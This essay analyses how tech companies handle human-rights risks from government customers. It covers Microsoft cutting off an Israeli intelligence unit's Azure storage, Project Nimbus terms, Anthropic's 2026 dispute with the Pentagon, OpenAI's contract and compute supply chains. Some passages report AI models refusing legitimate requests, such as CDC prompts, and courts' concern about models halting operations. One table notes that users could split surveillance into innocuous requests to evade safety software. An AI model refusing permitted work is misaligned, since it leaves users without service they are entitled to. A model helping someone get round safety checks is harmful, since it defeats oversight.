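The relationship was probably not crucial to Microsoft's revenue. In 2023, Microsoft expected it to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Even $900 million would have averaged $180 million a year, less than 0.1% of Microsoft's annual revenue of about $280 billion.

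### What Microsoft could learn without opening the files

Microsoft and Covington examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not read the ministry's data. Smith defended the decision not to read it on grounds of customer privacy. He thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which was based partly on sources that Microsoft couldn't reach without breaking its commitments.

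Such records can reveal more than billing data. If the customer needed special engineering, for example, the provider's staff will have discussed why. The leaked documents record daily contact between the unit and Microsoft, and an intention to move up to 70% of the unit's data to Azure. An intelligence source said that Microsoft's Israeli managers knew the files were audio and that the unit had run out of space, so they could easily have guessed what was on them.

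The volume alone would have justified asking a signals intelligence agency whose calls these were. If the 200 million hours had all come from 50,000 suspects, each would have accounted for 4,000 hours, or about three hours of calls a day since the beginning of 2022. The real share of audio may have been much smaller, so this doesn't prove mass surveillance.

Billing records can't show what a particular recording contained or whether it led to an airstrike. To find out, someone would have to see the data or question the people who used it. Customers are right to object if a cloud provider searches their files every time a newspaper makes an accusation. But the provider can require a customer to explain suspicious use, or to let an independent examiner inspect a sample, and can suspend the service if the customer refuses.

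Microsoft did part of this. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft has not published the ministry's answer, if there was one.

### The final findings and the departures in Israel

The June summary was brief. Covington had finished its work, and its factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft announced five reforms:

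- stricter reviews before it signs contracts related to national security
- closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances in some countries outside the United States
- regular reviews of its policies and how it applies them when circumstances change, including in conflict zones
- clearer guidance for staff on acceptable use
- a channel through which employees can report concerns about misuse, anonymously if they wish

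The security clearance reform may be the most important, because an employee with a clearance may be legally barred from telling headquarters what a military customer is doing. A multinational could then have staff who understand the problem while its lawyers truthfully report that the company has no evidence of it. Training can't fully fix this, so before a company sells to an intelligence agency, it needs an agreement that lets someone outside the local sales office find out what the service is for.

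Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli sales office, and several governance managers left after an investigation into whether the office had been open with headquarters about how Israel's defense ministry used Azure. The investigation also covered other military units. Microsoft France took over the office temporarily.

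Microsoft had announced Haimovich's departure as an ordinary change of leadership, and it declined to comment on the Globes report. No Azure for Apartheid, a group founded by former employees, accused the company of trying to hide its actions, according to The National (2026). The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) criticises the June summary for leaving out the departures. The criticism is fair because outsiders can't judge whether the reforms address the cause without knowing whether the Israeli office misled headquarters or headquarters failed to ask.

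### Whether the shutdown changed anything

Microsoft disabled some services, but it is unclear whether anyone in Gaza or the West Bank was under less surveillance afterwards.

Davies and Abraham's sources said that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the amount at up to 8,000 terabytes. Moving that much data over a connection of 100 gigabits a second would take

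(8 × 10^15 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 640,000 seconds, or about seven and a half days

Cloud providers normally measure outgoing traffic because they charge for it, so Microsoft could probably have seen a transfer on this scale without reading any of the files. It might have tried to block the transfer, but that would have meant seizing a government's intelligence records based on a news report. Blocking the transfer would also have kept the recordings on Microsoft's servers, when the aim was to end its part in the surveillance. A more modest step would have been to preserve records of how much data left, when, and where it went. These might later help victims or a court, and would not reveal what the files contained.

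Nobody has publicly confirmed that the recordings went to Amazon. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered questions from the Guardian or CBS News. In November 2026 the Guardian published new documents showing that the military had moved 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud for use with facial recognition, according to Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026), a Turkish-language report. Zazoom's *Israele ha usato i servizi di Amazon per sorvegliare i palestinesi* (2026), an Italian summary, dates the transfer to the first months of the war, long before Microsoft acted, so it does not prove that the surveillance later moved from Microsoft to Amazon. The military was already using Amazon as a second supplier, which would have made any later switch easier.

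There is better evidence of a general move away from Microsoft. Globes reported in May 2026 that, by some estimates, defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google in recent months. Microsoft still supplied mainly simpler products, such as desktop software.

An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the shutdown would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official had a reason to deny any damage, since admitting it might encourage other companies to follow Microsoft. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* argued that losing the ability to store calls could harm Israel's security. If the unit had already copied the recordings elsewhere, the official's claim was probably more accurate.

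Nobody seems to have planned for how the shutdown might affect criminal prosecutions. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that the restrictions were complicating the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. He had asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors were using as evidence. His request doesn't establish that the recordings are unreliable. But a supplier that disables an account should preserve whatever courts may need, for victims of any side, and arrange for the courts to get it.

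The shutdown was only partial, which also limits what it could achieve. The ministry had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft wouldn't tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of them. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with cloud and AI services, including language translation. Translation has many harmless uses, but the military reportedly used it on intercepted calls, so selling it without a published safeguard is hard to reconcile with the reason for the shutdown.

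Hossam Nasr, an organiser with No Azure for Apartheid, was among more than a dozen employees fired or arrested after protests. He called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but objected that most of the contract remained intact. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision and asked Microsoft to investigate all its sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. In May 2026, the digital rights group EFF joined Amnesty and others in calling on Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses.

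In December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well the company's human rights due diligence worked, according to The National (2026). A year later, legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) argues that the remaining contracts are probably contributing substantially to violations of international law.

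Microsoft can defend leaving in stages. Ending all its services would stop its work protecting Israeli computer networks that civilians depend on, and would leave it with no influence over the ministry. But a company that stays for these reasons should be able to show how it is using its influence. Microsoft's reforms mostly concern its own procedures, and it has not published any condition the ministry must meet to keep the remaining services.

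### Project Nimbus and the power to suspend

In 2021, Israel chose Amazon and Google over Microsoft, which had also bid, to supply its main government cloud, Project Nimbus. Losing the contract seems to have left Microsoft with more power over the Israeli military than the winners have, because Microsoft could still enforce its standard terms.

An investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, reprinted in The Wire, reports that the Nimbus contract prohibits Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* adds that the companies can't suspend or revoke Israel's access.

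The contract also reportedly requires the company to signal secretly to Israel if a foreign court obtains Israeli data and forbids the company to tell Israel. The company does this by paying Israel a sum that identifies the court's country, or 100,000 shekels if identifying the country would also be unlawful. The Guardian presented a legal opinion that these payments would get around American and European laws against revealing such orders.

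| | Microsoft and the defence ministry | Project Nimbus, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Ban mass surveillance of civilians | Apply on paper, but a breach doesn't justify restricting use |
| Power to suspend | Yes, and Microsoft used it | None |
| Location of the data | Partly in the Netherlands and Ireland | Data centres in Israel |
| Foreign legal orders | Israeli officials feared orders to restrict service | A coded payment warns Israel about orders for data |

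The clauses make sense from Israel's point of view. Its Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that European human rights laws might lead courts to order cloud companies to restrict services. A government that runs hospitals and tax offices on a foreign company's cloud has a legitimate interest in making sure the company can't cut them off during a political dispute. But Israel could have protected those services without protecting a military unit that breaks the rules.

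Google and Amazon denied that they evade their legal obligations. Google said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus, and has long said that the project isn't aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. Amazon said that it respects its customers' privacy, can't see what they run, and has no process for evading the confidentiality duties that come with binding orders.

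Google's policy may well apply to Israel, but if the leaked terms are accurate, Google can't restrict service when Israel breaks it. Google could only complain, or break the contract and accept the consequences. Amazon's point about visibility is stronger than Google's answer. However, Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026), a Greek report on the Guardian's November documents, says that the military had told Amazon about its use of facial recognition on Palestinians. If so, Amazon could have known about this use without reading the files.

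A company that has signed such a clause can't fairly cite it later as an excuse for staying, because it gave up the power to leave in return for the business. For long-term contracts that are hard to end, the OECD suggests a plan to phase out whatever causes or contributes to harm. Amazon or Google could begin by declining new work for the units concerned, if the contract allows it, and, when the contract comes up for renewal, by insisting on a right to suspend service.

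The clause may also spread, because any government that saw Microsoft cut off an intelligence unit has a reason to demand Nimbus-style terms from its next supplier. If one large provider agrees, the others will be under pressure to do the same. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* suggests that other companies might use Microsoft's decision as a precedent for leaving, but also that rivals might take the business. Each provider could separately announce that it will never sign a contract that gives up its right to stop serious abuse. This would avoid an agreement between competitors, but the first company to do it would lose some contracts.

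### When to leave although the customer can go elsewhere

The possibility of switching reduces what a supplier achieves by leaving, but rarely to nothing. Suppose a customer intends to run a harmful system for another 24 months. Its supplier leaves, the customer needs two months to move to a rival, and the replacement works 90% as well. Leaving then prevents

2 + (0.1 × 22) = 4.2 months' worth of harm

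or about 18% of the total. If the customer moves before the supplier acts, as Unit 8200 apparently did, there is no gap and the benefit falls to 2.4 months.

Now suppose the supplier stays and might persuade the customer to stop after six months, which would prevent 18 months of harm. Staying is better if the chance of success is above 4.2 ÷ 18, or about 23%. A lab might have a chance that high with a careless insurer, but it is very unlikely that Microsoft did with an intelligence agency whose commander wanted to record everyone.

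Under the UN Principles, a supplier that is contributing to the harm has to end its own part, whatever the result of this comparison. If +972 Magazine's sources are right that Microsoft's engineers built a special area of Azure for the unit, and that its Israeli managers understood why, Microsoft was probably contributing to the surveillance. If so, it had to stop supplying those services even if it expected Amazon to host the recordings the following week. If Microsoft knew as little as it says, it was closer to being directly linked to the harm, at least until the first credible report, and had more freedom to weigh the consequences.

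Microsoft's withdrawal can matter even if Palestinians remain under surveillance, though a critic might say it only keeps the company's conscience clean. If every supplier stayed because a rival would replace it, the customer would never have to look for another supplier. Leaving publicly also puts the rival on notice. Since September 2025, Amazon has had reason to ask what Unit 8200 might bring to its cloud, and it can no longer plausibly claim that nobody warned it.

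How much a withdrawal hurts the customer also depends on how easily it can replace the service. One source said that using Azure was already significantly more expensive than buying servers would have been, so Unit 8200 had the money to solve the problem in other ways. But Lawfare notes that the unit had turned to Microsoft after deciding that it lacked the infrastructure to store a whole population's calls. Only a few companies can offer storage on that scale at short notice. If two or three of them refused, the unit might have had to delete recordings or go back to storing only suspects' calls.

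The strongest argument for continuing service is that withdrawing it would remove the last supplier able to object. If the recordings did move to a cloud covered by the Nimbus terms, they went from a company that could suspend the unit to one that reportedly can't. That loss matters, but the power to suspend was useful only if Microsoft was willing to use it. If Microsoft had kept hosting the recordings to stop them from going to Amazon, it would have been supplying the surveillance indefinitely to keep a power it had decided not to use.

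Microsoft still has some leverage of this kind. Its contract with the ministry is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to reduce it. The ministry has resisted pressure from Israeli finance officials to replace Microsoft's desktop software with Google's, which suggests it would find the change inconvenient. Microsoft could renew only if the ministry names an official to answer questions about suspicious use, accepts an independent examiner whom both sides trust, and agrees not to move disabled projects to another subscription. The ministry might refuse, and a government can retaliate in ways an ordinary customer can't, but Microsoft has its best chance of getting these terms before it signs.

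## When a government customer pushes back

Microsoft could cut off an Israeli military unit without much fear for the rest of its business. A lab that sells to its own government is in a weaker position, because the government can ban its products, scare away its other customers and try to force it to keep supplying them. Anthropic faced all three threats in February 2026, after it refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

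### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under looser rules than those for Anthropic's ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the rules allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always banned the two disputed uses. The bans didn't seem to trouble the department at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts of the same size.

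That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. He allowed 180 days for the change, according to Gates in *Legal Report*.

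On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

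Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

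Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. Hegseth relied on two laws that let him exclude risky suppliers: section 3252, which concerns sensitive military systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Anthropic, the government had never used the label against an American company. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

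Anthropic sued on 9 March, in San Francisco over the first law and in Washington over the second:

| Date in 2026 | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin suspends Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the first designation | |
| 8 April | | The appeals court refuses to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic in a 59-page decision | |
| 25 September | | The appeals court upholds the second designation, 2–1 |
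| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued that a contractor shouldn't be able to use its terms of service to prevent a lawful military action that elected officials have decided on. Voters can remove a president and Congress can stop funding a war, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier on which missions depend creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

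The uncertainty could matter most in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer can't reasonably phone a company while missiles are in the air. The terms are also hard to apply. A system that shoots down incoming drones faster than a person could react is autonomous in some sense. Few people would want to ban it, but someone would have to decide whether the contract prohibits it.

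Models also refuse requests that their makers would have allowed, and on a battlefield such a refusal could get people killed. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that is true, accepting the limits would have changed little for the department in practice. But it would have set a precedent, and the department might then have had to track a different list of forbidden uses for every supplier.

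### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. On weapons, Amodei told the department that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. A manufacturer is usually well placed to know what its product can't do, and it doesn't take control of military decisions by stating those limits, as a helicopter maker does when it specifies a maximum load. Tests could also settle much of this disagreement. The two sides might have agreed on how reliable a model had to be, and lifted the ban for any model that passed.

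The surveillance limit was about rights. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy records of where people's phones have been. It would never have had enough staff to turn them into a file on every citizen, but a model could do so cheaply. If the law doesn't yet address this kind of surveillance, a promise to use Claude only in lawful ways protects people less than it appears to.

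This is a serious argument, but Anthropic has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow, so the Pentagon's point about elected officials is stronger here than on weapons. One reply is that, under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should respect rights even where local law doesn't protect them. By that standard, however, Anthropic's limit is too narrow, because it protects only Americans, although foreigners have the same right to privacy. A similar limit would not have protected the Palestinians whose calls Israel's Unit 8200 recorded.

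Anthropic also denied that it wanted a veto. Amodei said the company had never objected to any particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Michael pointed to an Anthropic executive who had asked another contractor about Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it.

According to evidence the government didn't dispute, Anthropic couldn't have interfered because it can't see the department's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model the department has deployed. This lack of access makes the Pentagon's fear of a veto much less convincing, but it also means Anthropic had almost no way to find out whether the department was complying with the contract. Anthropic's two limits existed only in that contract. They would have worked mainly through the department's own lawyers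 and officers, some of whom might have hesitated to break a signed agreement or reported a colleague who did.

### What the courts decided, and what they didn't

Lin ruled in August that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism. The government took its reasons for the first designation from a four-page memo by Michael, who complained that Anthropic had used the negotiations for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin took these complaints as direct evidence that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the punishment.

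She also found that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before acting. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. This was a misunderstanding that Anthropic could easily have corrected.

Lin then held that section 3252, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, didn't apply to Anthropic. She read it as covering hidden acts, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The government's conduct also suggested that it didn't fear sabotage. It had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, kept negotiating after the designation, and later discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic.

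None of this gives a lab the right to impose usage limits on the government. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her March injunction had allowed it to switch suppliers. If the department had quietly ended the contract because it wanted a model without restrictions, Anthropic would probably have had no case. Lin protected Anthropic's freedom to explain its limits in public without punishment from the state. She distinguished between ending a contract, as any customer might, and using state power to order every agency and contractor to shun a company.

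The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took a very different view of the second designation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the department's decision. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Katsas also found that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

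Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The two courts were partly addressing different concerns. Lin found that Anthropic can't interfere with a model the department is already using. Katsas's concern remains, though, because a model trained to refuse something will refuse it without further action by its maker. The department tests each new version of Claude before using it, so it can look for such refusals in advance. Government lawyers told Lin that a model is too "staggeringly enormous and opaque" for the department to evaluate like a piece of hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. But that description fits every lab's models, so it doesn't explain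 why the department should exclude only Anthropic's.

They also disagree about whether a supplier needs bad intentions to count as a risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that the majority's rule gives the secretary power over all contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". If the ruling stands, a contractor that insists on a limit could lose far more than the contract it is negotiating, even if it behaves honestly.

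In September, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He had lost in San Francisco, but Lin had struck down only one of the two designations, and the second still kept Claude out of military systems. Her ruling was still in force in late September, so civilian agencies could use Claude again, and defence contractors could use it for their other work.

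That seems to be the position in December 2026. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement included two principles much like Anthropic's limits: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force.

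The Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it had punished Anthropic for requesting, probably because OpenAI's version relied on existing law, while Anthropic wanted limits that would apply whatever the law allowed. Altman said that the department already reflected the two principles "in law and policy". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that the agreement permits any use the government considers legal.

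Many of OpenAI's customers were angry, and Gates reports that at least 1.5 million people stopped using ChatGPT. On 2 March, OpenAI published new wording for its Pentagon contract. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the wording, which bans intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including "deliberate tracking" with personal data bought from companies. Altman added that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited a report that the two sides had not yet formally signed the revision.

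The clause on purchased data is a definite improvement because it addresses the kind of surveillance Anthropic feared the law would allow. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a gap. An agency that collects foreigners' messages will also collect some from Americans, and could say it never intended to.

OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's, because its models run only in the cloud, its own safety software stays in place, and its staff with security clearances are involved. Each safeguard could catch something, but each has a weakness:

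| Safeguard | What it could prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contract wording | Uses that the department's own lawyers recognise as forbidden | The department interprets the law and can keep the facts secret |
| Cloud-only deployment | A model running inside a drone or missile | A weapon could still connect to the cloud |
| Safety software | Single requests that are clearly forbidden | Users can split surveillance into many ordinary-looking requests |
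| Staff with clearances | Patterns that the software misses | Secrecy rules may stop them from telling their managers |

Microsoft may have run into the last problem in Israel.

The Pentagon also seems to have wanted weaker technical safeguards. The Intercept obtained a contract document that describes special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI says the document was the department's draft and that the company rejected the phrase. Even on that account, the department asked for a model that would rarely refuse. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The government blacked out the corresponding section in the version for classified networks, so outsiders can't verify OpenAI's account.

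The September ruling creates a further problem for OpenAI. Its software could stop a mission, which Anthropic's two limits couldn't do because they were only contract terms. Katsas counted this kind of interference against Claude, so if OpenAI's safeguards ever blocked something the military badly wanted, the department could cite the ruling to threaten OpenAI with the same label. This risk increases as OpenAI gets better at enforcing its limits.

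### What each side could withhold

Anthropic and the Pentagon could each hurt the other, but not equally:

| | What it could withhold or impose | What weakened the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New versions of Claude and engineers' help | Rivals were ready to supply, and Anthropic couldn't switch off existing copies |
| The Pentagon as a customer | A contract worth up to $200 million | Anthropic had plenty of other customers |
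| The government as a state | All federal business, contractors' business, and an order to supply | The courts, and the government's own need for Claude |

The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the government's full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A loss of $3 billion would be about 30 times the contract's maximum annual value. The government could therefore threaten Anthropic with losing much more than the government's own payments, whereas an insurer in a dispute with a lab can withdraw only its own money.

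Hegseth's order could have done more damage through Anthropic's compute suppliers. Gates quotes Adam Conner, of the think tank Center for American Progress, who pointed out that Claude runs on servers owned by Amazon and Google, both defence contractors. If they had obeyed the order literally, they would have had to drop Anthropic, and no other provider had enough capacity to take it on. Conner expected that Claude would have gone offline.

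The government needed Anthropic more than its language suggested. The military was reportedly using Claude in the war with Iran days after announcing the break. A memo of 5 March gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was still moving its classified work.

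Anthropic might have exploited those months by refusing to help with the move. That would have been wrong, because people's lives could have depended on the software, and it would also have confirmed the Pentagon's fears. But offering to help meant giving up much of its leverage. Anthropic regained some in April with its Mythos model. The government was soon discussing how to use the model for cybersecurity, and according to news reports in the court record, the NSA had begun deploying it.

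Public opinion helped Anthropic too. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) notes that Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision. If a third of the 1.5 million people who left ChatGPT had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $120 million a year, more than a contract like Anthropic's was worth. But a lab can't count on this support, especially in a dispute that is harder to explain.

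### What a willing rival does to leverage

Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors to choose from. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Google and xAI had already accepted "all lawful uses" and removed some of their models' restrictions. OpenAI had also accepted the clause for GenAI.mil, but was offering the standard ChatGPT with its usual safeguards.

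Suppose Claude is worth 100 units a year to the Pentagon, the next-best model is worth 90, and switching causes a one-time loss of 20. The Pentagon would then lose 30 units in the first year by dropping Claude, and 10 in each later year. Without a rival model, it would lose 100 every year. If the Pentagon thinks it would lose 40 a year by accepting Anthropic's limits, mainly because other suppliers would ask for similar ones, it will accept them only if it has no alternative.

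OpenAI says it signed partly to calm the dispute. It asked the government to offer every lab the same terms and to try to reach a settlement with Anthropic. It may well have been sincere, but by signing so quickly it gave the Pentagon a replacement on the day Anthropic's refusal was supposed to put pressure on the Pentagon. Waiting a week might have done more to bring about the settlement OpenAI said it wanted.

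If all four labs had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept those limits, do without the best models, or try to compel the labs to supply them. Compelling four companies would have been harder to defend in court and in Congress than compelling one. Competition law would have made an agreement among the labs risky, but each could still have announced its own limits before negotiations began, though the first lab to give way would have won the contracts.

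American competition law generally leaves companies free to lobby and go to court together, and some did. A brief by Industry Trade Associations (2026) supported Anthropic in Washington, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed their own in a personal capacity. After the September ruling, CCIA, one of the associations, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision left contractors uncertain about what might now count as a risk. This support had limits, because a contractor can object to the blacklist, which might one day be used against it, and still sell the Pentagon a model for any lawful purpose.

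### Whether Congress should decide instead

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) joined a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the EFF thinks Congress, not company policy, should protect people's privacy. There is a good case for this, because a law would bind the Pentagon whichever lab it bought from, so a willing rival couldn't undermine it. The protection also wouldn't disappear if a lab changed its chief executive or badly needed the money.

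A law would also answer the Pentagon's main objection, because elected representatives would set the limits. If Parnell was right that the department doesn't want to carry out mass surveillance of Americans, it would have little reason to oppose a law that clearly forbids such surveillance, including when an agency buys the data. Congress could also require human control over lethal force and decide what evidence of reliability would justify an exception, which no single lab can do for the whole military.

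But Congress may take years to act, and the UN Guiding Principles don't allow a company to ignore a serious risk while it waits. A lab could write into its contracts that a limit lapses once Congress passes a law on the same use. The limit would protect people in the meantime, and the Pentagon would find it harder to argue that the lab was trying to take a decision away from elected officials.

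## What labs can ask of their compute suppliers

AI labs are also customers, and the largest can ask how their suppliers generate electricity, treat workers and guard their sites. Anthropic, which struggled to impose two conditions on one of its own customers, the Pentagon, has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing power and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). One of its suppliers, SpaceX, has powered a data centre in Memphis with dozens of gas turbines that had no federal air permits.

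### The harms that come with rented computing power

Johnston (2025), in *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, a study in the Stanford Technology Law Review, separates the harms of making an AI system from the harms of using it. Johnston argues that AI companies seem to regard the first group as outside their responsibility. The UN Guiding Principles cover both groups. Rented computing power can link a lab to at least five kinds of harm:

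| Harm | Who suffers | Whom the lab could press |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution and noise from power generation | People living nearby | The data centre operator |
| Heavy water use for cooling | Homes and farms on the same supply | The operator |
| Unsafe or underpaid work on building sites and in electronics factories | Builders and factory workers | The operator and the server makers |
| Forced labour, child labour and ruined land at mines | Miners and nearby villages | Chip makers, which can press their own suppliers |
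| Weak security at the host site | Anyone attacked with a stolen model | The operator or cloud provider |

Johnston cites an estimate that even a small data centre, drawing one megawatt, may use 26 million litres of water a year. At that rate, a 300-megawatt site would use 7.8 billion litres a year, or about 21 million litres a day. The real figure could be much lower, depending on how the operator cools the machines. Companies rarely consider water risk when choosing where to build, so a lab can probably achieve most by raising it before the operator has chosen a site.

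A lab that rents chips through a cloud provider has no contract with the company that designed them, the factory that made them or the smelter that supplied the metal. But the hardware chain is highly concentrated, with Nvidia designing many of the chips and TSMC in Taiwan manufacturing many of them. Johnston notes that this concentration could help regulators focus. It could also help buyers, though a company with few rivals can ignore a customer's questions. After what happened to Congolese miners, a lab should ask for evidence about particular mines and smelters rather than a promise to avoid a country.

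Security failures differ from the other harms because the lab is also a potential victim. Someone could steal its model, so it has a selfish reason to negotiate over guards, locks and access records. Nobody in the negotiations has a similar incentive to protect the neighbours of a power plant.

In most of these cases the lab is only linked to the harm, but it could also contribute to it, as a clothing brand does when it sets a supplier an impossible delivery date. A lab that wants tens of thousands of chips running within weeks gives the operator a reason to choose the fastest source of power over the cleanest.

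### How much bargaining power a lab has

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion. Google rents from SpaceX too, and sells computing power to Anthropic:

| Buyer and supplier | Amount | How the buyer can leave |
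|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 on one agreement and March on the other |
| Google and SpaceX | $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 | 90 days' notice from 2027 |
| Anthropic and Google | At least $121.3 billion | Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity |

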